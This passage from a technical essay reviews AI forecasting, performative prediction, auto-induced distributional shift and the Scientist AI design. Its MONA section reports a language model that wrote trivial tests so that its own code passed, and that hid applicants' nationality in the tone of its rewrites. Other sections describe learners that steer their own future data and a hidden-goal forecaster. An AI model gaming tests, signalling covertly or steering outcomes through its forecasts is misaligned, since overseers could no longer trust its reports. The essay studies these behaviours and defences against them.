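Leaks are worse in training than in testing because the model learns to rely on them. Chandak and colleagues used a model to check questions, and over 40 per cent of those it selected contained the answer in their wording. A model trained on the uncorrected questions became worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for such shortcuts. Removing the leaks reversed the decline.

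Repeating questions has a similar effect. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in date order, because by a second pass it would already have been trained on the result. Paleka and colleagues point out that even in a single pass, the model has learned about earlier events by the time it trains on later ones, so it practices forecasting only a short way ahead.

The surest protection against leaks is to save the evidence before the event, as Tao and colleagues did. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news and stopped a month before each question resolved, which leaves out the most recent news but adds a margin of safety. Paleka and colleagues argue that the published results can't be trusted without ruling leaks out, though they don't claim to have proved that leaks inflated them.

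### How AI forecasters compare with people

Live tournaments avoid these leaks because nobody knows the answers yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters did better than the bots in all four of Metaculus's quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of those leads could have been due to chance. Metaculus (2026) said in February that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

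The gap seems to have closed faster than that. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on its benchmark. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Some of the companies behind these systems backtest them by re-running them on past questions with old data and learning from the mistakes.

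Both results have critics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment's business is superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes tournament wins as more like exhibition results than stringent contests, even though its writer works with an AI forecasting company and thinks the machines are now close to people.

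Market prices are harder to beat. In Tao and colleagues' test, the best model available when the questions opened had a squared error of 0.217, compared with 0.176 for the market. The test used general models with simple instructions, not the specialised systems that win tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, which gives them the market price, had reliably beaten that price by August.

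Language models are weaker at the conditional forecasts described in the previous section. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* rates the best AI forecasters as equal to or better than top humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse on them. Nobody has yet shown that they have caught up.

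### What changes when people read the answers

People have begun to act on these forecasts. Hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In the same article, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, said that its forecasts probably already have a small impact on markets because customers trade on them. The diagram for such forecasts needs an arrow from the answer to the outcome, which makes it the same as the diagram for the public bankruptcy forecast.

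Despite that arrow, a system trained on past outcomes should keep acting as if its answers had no effect, according to Everitt and colleagues in their paper on safety frameworks. Developers often freeze the model before release, so it no longer receives a score, and Everitt and colleagues call the score at that point a kind of fiction. The system still behaves as though it were maximising its training score, so the incentives in the training diagram predict what it will do.

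If the training records in the first bankruptcy example come from a time when nobody read the forecaster's answers, training penalises the alarming answer of 0.95. The frozen model then keeps answering 0.1 after release, as the counterfactual oracle would. Like a forecaster scored against a panel, it can still drive lenders away as a side effect when the figure in the records is high.

The weak point of the argument is that training tests the model only on questions where its answer has no effect. A system that tries to match the outcome and a system that forecasts what would happen without its answer would answer every past question the same way, so they would earn the same score. They would differ only after release, when the first would give 0.95 and the second 0.1. Everitt and colleagues in effect predict that training produces something like the second system.

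That prediction is quite plausible for a model that simply turns articles into probabilities. It is less certain for a system that can predict how readers will react and has learned to aim for accuracy in general. Such a system may even learn from the records that forecasts move events, since the records include the effects of other people's forecasts. Everitt and colleagues assume that the system was designed or trained for the situation in its diagram, but release adds an arrow to that diagram, from the forecast to the event. Backtests can't settle the question, because past events can't react to the system's forecasts.

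The argument no longer applies if training continues on live questions. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day. At 20:00 an AI agent gets a batch of questions due to resolve the next day, searches the web and gives probabilities. At 20:30 the next evening, a program collects the available outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate over successive rounds.

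If a question hasn't resolved yet, its outcome can't leak into the evidence. But the outcome comes after the answer, so timing no longer prevents the answer from affecting it. One of Han and colleagues' example questions is about the next high temperature in Dallas, which a forecast won't change. A share price, however, could change if customers saw the forecast before the market closed.

| Training questions | Can the outcome affect the answer? | Can the answer affect the outcome? |
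|---|---|---|
| Past questions, with evidence saved before the event | No, if the choice of questions and the model's earlier training don't reveal it | No |
| Past questions, with evidence from a search today | Yes, through later text | No |
| Live questions, with answers kept private | No | No |
| Live questions, with published answers | No | Yes, through readers' reactions |

Training on private answers to live questions uses the counterfactual oracle's method, with a one-day wait for the score. It protects against both faults as long as the answers stay private until the event is over. Training on published answers brings back the control incentive if the forecasts can affect the outcomes. It can also favour models whose forecasts happened to make events more predictable, even if no single answer was chosen for that purpose. The next section describes experiments on this effect, and a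 later section describes a predictor whose training rules out such feedback.

An agent that can trade or post messages has further ways to affect the outcome. Hindustan Times reported that by September 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch had made 6 per cent since June on $100,000 by betting on Kalshi where its AI disagreed with the market. Tao and colleagues let a model trade on recorded prices, and it made no significant profit. Recorded prices don't move when the model buys, so training on them wouldn't reward pushing a price or changing an event. Training on real profits would give the model a control incentive on both the event and the source that settles it, like the traders who bought Bitcoin in the last ten seconds. If the agent can also publish what it writes, the decision node in the diagram has to include every post as well as the forecast.

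## Experiments on predictors that change their own future data

A forecaster that keeps learning from live questions may train on data that its own earlier answers have changed. Those answers can affect which companies its users ask about, who those users are and what the evidence looks like. An answer that can't affect its own score may still affect the score of a later answer, and an incentive test that examines one answer at a time will miss this.

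### One answer and a later score

Suppose a forecaster announces each month the probability that a company will miss its loan payment. The payment falls due before lenders read the forecast, so the forecast can't change the outcome it is scored on. But lenders read it before the next month, and they withdraw for good if the probability is 0.5 or more.

```
   +----------------------------+
   |                            v
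state 1 ····> answer 1 ----> score 1
   |              |
   |  +-----------+
   v  v
state 2 ····> answer 2 ----> score 2
   |                            ^
   +----------------------------+
```

Each state node stands for the company's situation in one month, including its lenders and whether it pays. The dotted arrow carries only the part of the state that the forecaster can see.

In the first month alone, no directed path runs from answer 1 through a state to score 1, so there is no control incentive on the company, and the forecaster is in the same position as the rain forecaster. The second month also appears harmless when taken alone. Across both months, however, a path runs from answer 1 through state 2 to score 2, so the diagram admits a control incentive on state 2 if the forecaster has reason to raise the total of both scores.

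Suppose the company misses a payment with probability 0.1 while its lenders are calm and 0.95 after they withdraw. If the forecaster answers 0.1 every month, its expected loss is 0.09 a month. If it instead answers 0.5 in the first month, which makes the lenders withdraw, its expected loss is 0.25 that month and 0.0475 in each later month. This raises the loss by 0.16 in the first month and lowers it by 0.0425 a month afterwards, so the forecaster is ahead by the end of the fifth month.

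Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove a matching result for reinforcement learning. An agent trained on a task's total reward has control incentives on all later states and rewards, but one trained only on the reward for its current step has none. Scoring each answer separately should therefore be enough to remove these incentives, provided nothing else in training compares total scores.

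### Two unit tests

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning algorithms optimise only the scores their designers give them. *Auto-induced distributional shift* occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if a given learner would pick up the behaviour with enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if not. An influence diagram can help show which incentives are present, but whether a learner acts on them also depends on the learning algorithm.

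The supervised test resembles the loan example. Each round, a learner predicts two random numbers and receives the squared error as its loss. Both numbers average zero, so predicting 0 for each minimizes the expected loss in that round. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first also varies, unless the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number in the previous round, in which case the first is exactly zero. If the first number's usual variance is 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average loss of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number reduces the average loss to about 1.25, and a learner that does this fails the test.

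In the other test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The designers instructed the learner to maximise only its current reward, so defecting is the intended behaviour and cooperating counts as a failure.

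Ordinary learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues trained the predictor with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the predictions a little after each error, and the player with REINFORCE, which makes rewarded moves more likely.

### Selection by an outer loop

The researchers then added an *outer loop*, a process that trains or selects the learners themselves. Their main example was *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners now often failed both tests. Failures were more common in large populations, where an unusual learner is more likely to appear, and with short intervals, because selection happens more often.

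The loan forecasts show why selection can have this effect. Suppose a firm runs 20 forecasters, each with its own group of 1,000 similar but unconnected companies, and after a year keeps the one with the lowest average loss. Nineteen forecast 0.1 every month, for an expected loss of 0.09. The other happens to forecast 0.5 for all its companies in January, which drives their lenders away, and forecasts 0.95 from then on. Its expected loss over the year is 0.064. With so many companies, chance differences largely average out, so this forecaster will almost certainly win, although it never took later months into account. The firm compared the forecasters after the lenders had left, so the comparison rewarded the January forecast's effect on later losses, which the monthly score leaves out.

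Population-based training also caused failures when selection took place after every step, which a longer horizon can't explain. The likely reason is that a learner's present policy is correlated with its past behaviour. In an example based on one in the paper, five players all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so selection copies it over another player. In the next round, the copy also earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because of its own earlier defection. One round later both earn −0.5, and selection copies cooperators over them.

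To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments with the game. The first replaced population-based training with a REINFORCE outer loop that rewarded the sum of the last few steps, and it caused failures only when the interval was longer than one step. The second used Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each move and usually picks the better one, without an outer loop. Ten of 30 runs learned to cooperate most of the time. These learners had mostly seen cooperation follow cooperation and defection follow defection, which made cooperation look better than it was. Q-learning learned to cooperate only from a particular starting point and otherwise always learned to defect.

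| Learner | Result | Result when learners swap environments |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent or REINFORCE alone | Passes almost always | Not needed |
| Population-based training as outer loop | Often fails both tests with large populations and short intervals | Near the level without an outer loop, with some exceptions |
| REINFORCE as outer loop (game only) | Fails when the interval is longer than one step | Failures largely disappear |
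| Q-learning alone (game only) | Fails in 10 of 30 runs | No run mostly cooperates |

### Moving learners between environments

The last column of the table covers the paper's remedy, *context swapping*, which uses one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours doing so. If the firm rotated its 20 forecasters among the groups of companies each month, the one that answered 0.5 in January would take the loss of 0.25 and another forecaster would get February's easy questions.

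Swapping worked less well with ten learners and selection after every step, where up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative. It also assumes that the copies don't affect one another. Swapping forecasters of the same company would not meet this condition, because the lenders would still be gone whichever forecaster came next.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each reader would click, and the site used those predictions to choose the article at the top. Readers became more interested in the topic of that article. They also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them.

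The researchers compared 20 learners with and without population-based training, which selected them for accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Selection made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and their interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the site.

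Some drift would happen with any recommender, because the researchers built it into the simulation. The evidence for an incentive is that the selected learners caused more drift than the others at the same accuracy, but only above 60 per cent accuracy. Below that, they caused less. The result also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of readers and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

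Swapping failed in this experiment. It slowed learning when population-based training was not used, and it had no significant effect on the drift when population-based training was used. The copies of the site start with the same readers but diverge, so a recommender that suits one copy may not suit the next. Real groups of users differ even more, so it is doubtful that swapping would work in a deployed system.

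### Later tests with language models

These experiments used tiny learners, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the unit tests with language models. Some later work with language models adopted the idea of the shift without testing the incentive. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a model that summarises summaries, so its inputs come from earlier models. The paper uses Krueger and colleagues' term for this change in inputs but does not systematically measure its severity. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) examines the shift when language models learn from generated text. It reports that varied vocabulary in the training data amplified the shift, while varied meanings and better data reduced it. It also reports that text from one internet domain had little influence on what models generated for another.

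*MONA* comes closest to testing the incentive itself, by training Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one task, the model first gets a reward for writing valid and correct tests for a programming problem, then another for writing code that passes them. The tests it writes therefore affect its later reward, as in the loan example.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the test-writing step credit for the reward from the code-writing step. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example tests that all had the same right answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on tests it had not written. When Farquhar and colleagues gave each step credit only for its own reward, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Models in both groups tried trivial tests during training, but only those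 given credit for the later reward learned to rely on them.

This is good evidence that a language model can learn to use an early action's effect on a later score when training rewards it. Separate scoring did not lead to the trick in two-step tasks. But the experiment had no outer loop choosing among models by their final results, and such a loop caused most of the failures in 2020. The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve.

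In another of their experiments, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. When the two steps were scored separately, the model did not use nationality. The researchers then scored each rewrite by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewrite, and the frozen copy picked up the signal. The rewriting step was again rewarded for the final outcome, even though nothing rewarded it for helping the model's own later decision.

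### Stability and optimality

Research on performative prediction describes the same difference as one between two training targets. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) defined both in the paper that founded the field. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\ell$ its loss and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that arise after someone deploys the model.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data it has produced:

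$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would itself produce:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The formulas for stability and optimality differ only in the data used to evaluate a candidate model. The data stay fixed for stability while the developer searches for a better model, but change with every candidate for optimality. A self-consistent forecast is a stable point for a single event. Perdomo explains that a predictor is stable when the data it causes can't refute its optimality.

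Retraining on the latest data treats those data as fixed in each round, so it doesn't reward a model for changing them. If retraining converges, it converges to a stable point. The following example adapts the 2020 paper's biased coin to a group of companies, half of them weak and half sound. When the forecast probability of failure is 0.5, a weak company fails with probability 0.7 and a sound one with probability 0.3. Raising or lowering a company's forecast moves its actual probability of failure in the same direction by a fifth as much.

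A model trained on the initial data gives weak companies a 0.7 chance of failing. That forecast raises their actual chance to 0.74, so the next model forecasts 0.74, the one after that forecasts 0.748, and the sequence approaches 0.75. A developer who instead minimises the loss after deployment chooses 0.833. For sound companies, the corresponding forecasts are 0.25 and 0.167.

| What the developer minimises | Forecast for a weak company | Its chance of failing afterwards | Expected loss after deployment | Incentives |
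|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first data | 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.1940 | Response incentive on the accounts |
| Loss on the latest data, until nothing changes | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | Response incentive on the accounts |
| Loss after deployment | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 | Response incentive on the accounts, control incentive on failure |

The optimal model is wrong about both kinds of company, but it has the lowest loss because its exaggerated forecasts make the outcomes more certain. To confirm the control incentive, we keep the forecast at 0.833 but let the company react as if it had read 0.75, and the loss rises from 0.1833 to 0.1944. Under retraining, the same change makes no difference, because the loss the developer minimises doesn't depend on how the company reacts to the new forecast.

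The supervised unit test has the same structure. Gradient descent finds its stable point, which is to predict 0 for both numbers. With a variance of 1, the loss after deployment is lower for predictions just above 0.5. Population-based training pushes learners towards those predictions because it compares learners after their predictions have changed the data. An outer loop can therefore shift training from the stable point towards the lowest loss after deployment, without a change to the loss function.

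### Where retraining leads

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the model's effect on the data is small enough relative to how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. Otherwise it may never converge. For the regulator who rescues every company with an alarming forecast, the retrained model's forecast alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

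A forecaster with no control incentive can still settle at a bad stable point. In the first bankruptcy example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.95 are both stable. Retraining on records from calm years keeps the forecast at 0.1, but a single forecast above 0.5 drives the lenders away, and every later round of retraining then gives 0.95. The forecaster has no incentive to cause the bankruptcy, but retraining keeps the system in whichever state it enters.

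*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining when a model strongly influences the data it predicts. In its example, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the platform's own prediction, because the platform promotes videos it expects to do well. If the prediction has a weight of 2, each round of plain retraining doubles the influence of the old prediction, and the predictions never settle. With a large enough penalty on large predictions, they converge to values proportional to quality.

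If the influence is equally strong for all videos, the penalty makes the scale of the predictions wrong but preserves the order of the videos. That is enough for choosing which video to promote, but bankruptcy forecasting requires accurate probabilities. Hardt shows how to recover the correct scale from two successive rounds of retraining, but the method works only if the influence stays the same over time.

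He applies the same reasoning to language models that train on their own output. If 90 per cent of each training set comes from the latest model and 10 per cent is fresh human text, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by a tenth each round, and after 22 rounds it is less than a tenth of its original size. If developers also keep all the old data, each further halving of the gap multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about 1,000. These theorems assume learners that fit their data perfectly, so they don't show how quickly a real model recovers.

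Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) pointed out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable points can be far from optimal, and much later research has looked for ways to reach the optimum directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the optimum typically more desirable because its loss is lower. They explain that it is also harder to find, because a developer can check that a model is stable by retraining it on the data that results from its use, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing what every other model would have caused. Unless the developer can simulate people's reactions, this means trying different forecasts on them.

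If a forecaster's users don't want it to steer events, that preference for the optimum is a mistake, because the lower loss comes with the control incentive. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a medical example. A model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Minimising the loss after deployment can reward the model for that death. Retraining does not, but the next model still learns from the record that patients like this one die.

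## A predictor trained without feedback from its answers: Scientist AI

A forecaster that keeps retraining on recent outcomes learns from data that its earlier answers have influenced. Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero, fixes the training data before training starts and lets nothing that happens later affect that training run. Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's co-president and scientific director, and his co-authors proposed it in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents that pursue goals in the world.

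The design is meant to prevent what LawZero calls implicit agency, which is goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a system's answers. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview, traces agency to the actions open to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence. Scientist AI limits the actions and the goal-directedness while pursuing the intelligence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version. It lists requirements for the predictor and its training, and argues that a system meeting them is unlikely to be dangerous.

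### From records to probabilities

Developers first sort the training text. They treat direct measurements, computed results and proven statements as facts. They record almost everything else as a *communication act*, meaning that a named source said something at a certain time. An example is "The chief executive said in March that the company was solvent." "The company was solvent" is a separate statement whose truth is not observed, so the predictor has to estimate its probability.

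Suppose a company has a 50 per cent chance of being solvent, and chief executives claim solvency 95 per cent of the time when it is true and 80 per cent when it is false. A claim of solvency then raises the probability only to 54 per cent. A model trained to imitate text would learn that executives make these claims, but not how strongly the claims indicate solvency.

The predictor should approximate a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from some starting beliefs once one takes the evidence into account. If $P_0$ is the *prior*, meaning the starting beliefs, and $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ records, the target answer to question $y$ in context $x$ is

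$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

The prior covers possible causal models of the world and might, for example, favour those with short descriptions. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a training objective $J$ that is zero when the predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise, but don't specify its formula. The forecaster's score is the negative of $J$.

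A second component, the *explainer*, proposes unobserved statements that may bear on a question, such as "the lenders have withdrawn". Suppose the predictor, asked directly, gives a company a 0.4 chance of failing. It also gives a 0.3 chance that the lenders have withdrawn, and puts the chance of failure at 0.95 if they have and 0.1 if they have not. Those figures imply a 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.355 chance of failure, which contradicts the direct answer of 0.4. The objective is meant to penalise such contradictions.

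### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. This requirement covers the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions, so it also excludes the outer-loop selection that made learners change their own data in earlier experiments. Training may still penalise the predictor for forecasting a consequence wrongly.

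The formal definition of *consequence-invariance* uses shuffles of the future. A shuffle $\sigma$ rearranges the possible worlds but leaves the past unchanged and gives every event the same prior probability as before. Write $\sigma x$ and $\sigma y$ for the statements that $x$ and $y$ become after the shuffle, and $\sigma Q$ for the predictor that answers the shuffled questions. A predictor $Q$ and an objective $J$ are consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

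$$Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = Q(y \mid x), \qquad J(\sigma Q) = J(Q).$$

A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to turn one predictor into another as to turn the shuffled version of the first into the shuffled version of the second. The posterior is invariant. It equals the joint prior probability of $y$, $x$ and the dataset, divided by the joint prior probability of $x$ and the dataset. A shuffle does not change the dataset and preserves prior probabilities, so the ratio stays the same.

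One of the paper's examples shows what this rules out. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each minute. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast of that chance, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A forecaster with a hidden aim of bringing the marker to +10 could therefore announce 3/4 whenever the marker is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above, without any errors appearing in its record.

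Swapping left and right throughout the future is an allowed shuffle. An invariant predictor must therefore give a step right from 5 the same probability as a step left from −5, so its forecasts of a step right from those two positions add up to 1. The forecaster aiming for +10 announces 3/4 at both positions, so it isn't invariant. A forecaster that steers the marker towards 0 announces 1/4 at 5 and 3/4 at −5, which add up to 1, so it passes. The definition doesn't rule out goals that the shuffles leave unchanged.

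Real predictors make lopsided errors and will rarely be exactly invariant, so Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the objective and the training process. If the untrained predictors are symmetric too, training is as likely to produce a predictor that steers to −10 as one that steers to +10. This symmetry doesn't imply that either kind is rare.

### The incentives in a training run

Bengio and colleagues don't use the tests for response and control incentives, but the design is easy to draw as an influence diagram:

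```
                   +--------> posterior ---------+
                   |                             v
finances ----> fixed records ····> answer ----> score
   |                                 |
   |                                 v
   +--------------------------> world state
```

The diagram admits a response incentive on the records, which the predictor needs to match the posterior, and on the finances behind them. No directed path runs from the answer through the world state to the score, so there is no control incentive on the world state, whatever the numbers. The posterior plays the same role as the panel's estimate did for the bankruptcy forecaster and has the same weakness. If the records or the prior are misleading, the best answer is too.

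Having no path from the answer to the score is a different requirement from meeting the formal definition. An objective that rewarded the predictor for keeping the marker near 0 would pass the left-right test but fail the graph test, because its diagram would have a path from the answer through the marker to the score. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that any objective that rewards preferred outcomes violates their formal condition, and they leave the exact relationship to future work.

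### When the answer affects the event

The predictor must also forecast the effects of its own published answers, because lenders and investors will read them. The design treats a published answer as an intervention, something set from outside, so that the predictor doesn't take its own answer as evidence about the company. Developers train it on questions such as "how likely is failure if the system publishes 0.95?", but they don't use what it learns about an answer's effects to reward it for giving that answer. It can learn these effects from people's past reactions or from small experiments that the developers run and record.

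Write $\mathrm{do}(\tilde Q = q)$ for publishing $q$. A self-consistent answer is then one for which

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q = q)).$$

A separate program, the *scaffold*, decides what to release. It must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as choosing the self-consistent answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no answer is self-consistent, the scaffold can pick the one that comes closest. For the regulator who rescues any company with a forecast of 0.5 or more, the closest answer is 0.5, which is also what a forecaster scored by squared error announces.

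The scaffold can also decline to answer. It compares the predicted probability of a harmful event, which the designers specify, with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if it would raise the event's *log-odds* by a threshold amount or more. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose bankruptcy counts as the harm in the first bankruptcy example, where 0.1 and 0.95 are both self-consistent. Publishing 0.1 adds no risk, but publishing 0.95 raises the log-odds of bankruptcy from −2.20 to 2.94, so any threshold below 5.14 blocks it.

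The check has a drawback for a weaker company, which fails with probability 0.6 if lenders are calm and 0.95 if a forecast of 0.5 or more alarms them. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.95. Publishing it raises the log-odds of failure by 2.54, so a cautious scaffold withholds it and the lenders get no warning. The design assumes that withholding a forecast is safe, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is risky need separate analysis. Warnings about dangerous bridges are one such case.

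The scaffold does choose answers for their effects, so a diagram of its decision has a path from the release through the event to the predicted harm. The control incentive has moved from the trained network, where it is hard to see, to a written rule that people can read and change.

### The safety bound

Training might still accidentally produce a dangerous predictor, or one with an internal goal that the objective never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this. They call a predictor *dangerous* if using it with the scaffold's check in place raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They use the posterior to calculate the event's probability, so the definition excludes hazards that the records don't reveal.

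The argument groups predictors into narrow bands by their value of $J$. Within each band, some fraction of untrained predictors is dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such fraction in any band. Training may favour dangerous predictors within a band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which it multiplies their fraction. Write $\nu_t(\text{dangerous})$ for the probability that the predictor at step $t$ of training is dangerous. At every step,

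$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

In each band, the fraction of dangerous predictors after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times the fraction before training, which is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. Averaging over the bands proves that the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. If one untrained predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies that fraction by at most 100, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. If training could multiply it by a million, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing.

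$R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) had already argued that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. The 2026 paper illustrates this with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 messages for each. If 1 predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

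The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. A single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise one kind of manipulative message, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1 predictor in 1,000 had that blind spot, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 0.001. According to the paper's appendix, harmful predictors can be far less rare if harmful errors line up with directions in which many predictors vary while barely worsening $J$.

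$C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because consequence-invariance removes any signal that points training towards dangerous predictors. It could still be large if harmful errors happened to correlate with something training favours.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, given a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ |
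| $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small for serious harms | Argued, not established for any specific harm |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small | Argued from the missing training signal |
| Enough computation brings the predictor close to the posterior | Assumed |
| A system that used the exact posterior would be safe | Assumed, to be checked for each use |
| The prior and the choice of records favour no outcome | Assumed |

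Nobody can compute either factor directly. Developers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones, which could refute a claim that they are rare but couldn't confirm it. Readers who doubt the argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$ can rely instead on a simpler result, that a predictor close enough to the posterior is as safe as the posterior. That result doesn't cover the predictors that exist earlier in training.

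The bound also gives little protection in the bankruptcy example. One forecast above 0.5 is enough to drive the lenders away, so a predictor can do harm without coordination, and predictors that do so may be common. Bengio and colleagues exclude harms that a single honest mistake can cause. Protection in this case has to come from the missing arrow and the scaffold's check.

### Later training runs and other predictors

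The effects of published answers can't enter the current run's dataset, but they may enter a later run's dataset as ordinary records. Bengio and colleagues mention this without analysing it. Within each run, there is still no control incentive on what the answers bring about, because the score depends only on records that already exist. But in the later run, the effects of earlier answers are part of the past, which shuffles don't change, so invariance in that run gives no information about them. The assumption that the records favour no outcome is also harder to defend, since the system's own answers produced some of those records.

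A careful causal model can limit the damage. Suppose half of a group of similar companies received a failure forecast of 0.95 and the other half received 0.1. A model that ignored the forecasts would learn a blend of the two failure rates, but the new predictor can treat the published forecast as a cause and learn a separate rate for each. This works only if similar companies received different forecasts. If every weak company received 0.95 and every sound one received 0.1, the records can't show whether the weakness or the forecast caused the failures. Withholding some forecasts at random, as the counterfactual oracle does, would separate the two effects.

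Selection between runs is a more serious gap. Suppose developers try two versions of the design for a year, each with its own companies, and keep the version that better predicts the enlarged dataset. If one version's answers had driven lenders away, its companies would have become easier to predict and it would win, like the forecaster that a firm picked from 20 after a year. The ban on selecting by consequences covers only the choice among saved versions in one run, so developers would have to extend it to choices between runs. They could do this by comparing the two versions only on records from before either gave an answer.

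The guarantee also covers only one predictor. Two systems that forecast the same company can together sustain an alarm, as two counterfactual oracles can. If one publishes 0.95, the only self-consistent answer for the other is also 0.95. The second system's check finds no added harm because the lenders have already left.

### Answering with a set

When several answers are self-consistent, the scaffold has to choose one. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities that a rule determines in advance. In his example of the founder asking about her startup, the self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

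Let $f(C)$ be the probability of success after the system announces the set $C$, with $f(\emptyset) = 0.4$ if it gives no answer. Requiring that $f(C)$ lie inside $C$ is not enough. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet that requirement and have no element in common, so the system would again have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also always meets it, but gives the founder no information.

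Heitzig therefore asks for more. Someone who hears a set may settle on any part of it and act on that, so the set should contain exactly the probabilities that such readings lead to:

$$C = \{ f(C') : C' \subseteq C \}.$$

Sets with this property are fixed points of the operation on the right-hand side. Adding elements to the input set can only add elements to the output, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that the operation has a *least fixed point*, which every other fixed point contains. The system reports the least fixed point.

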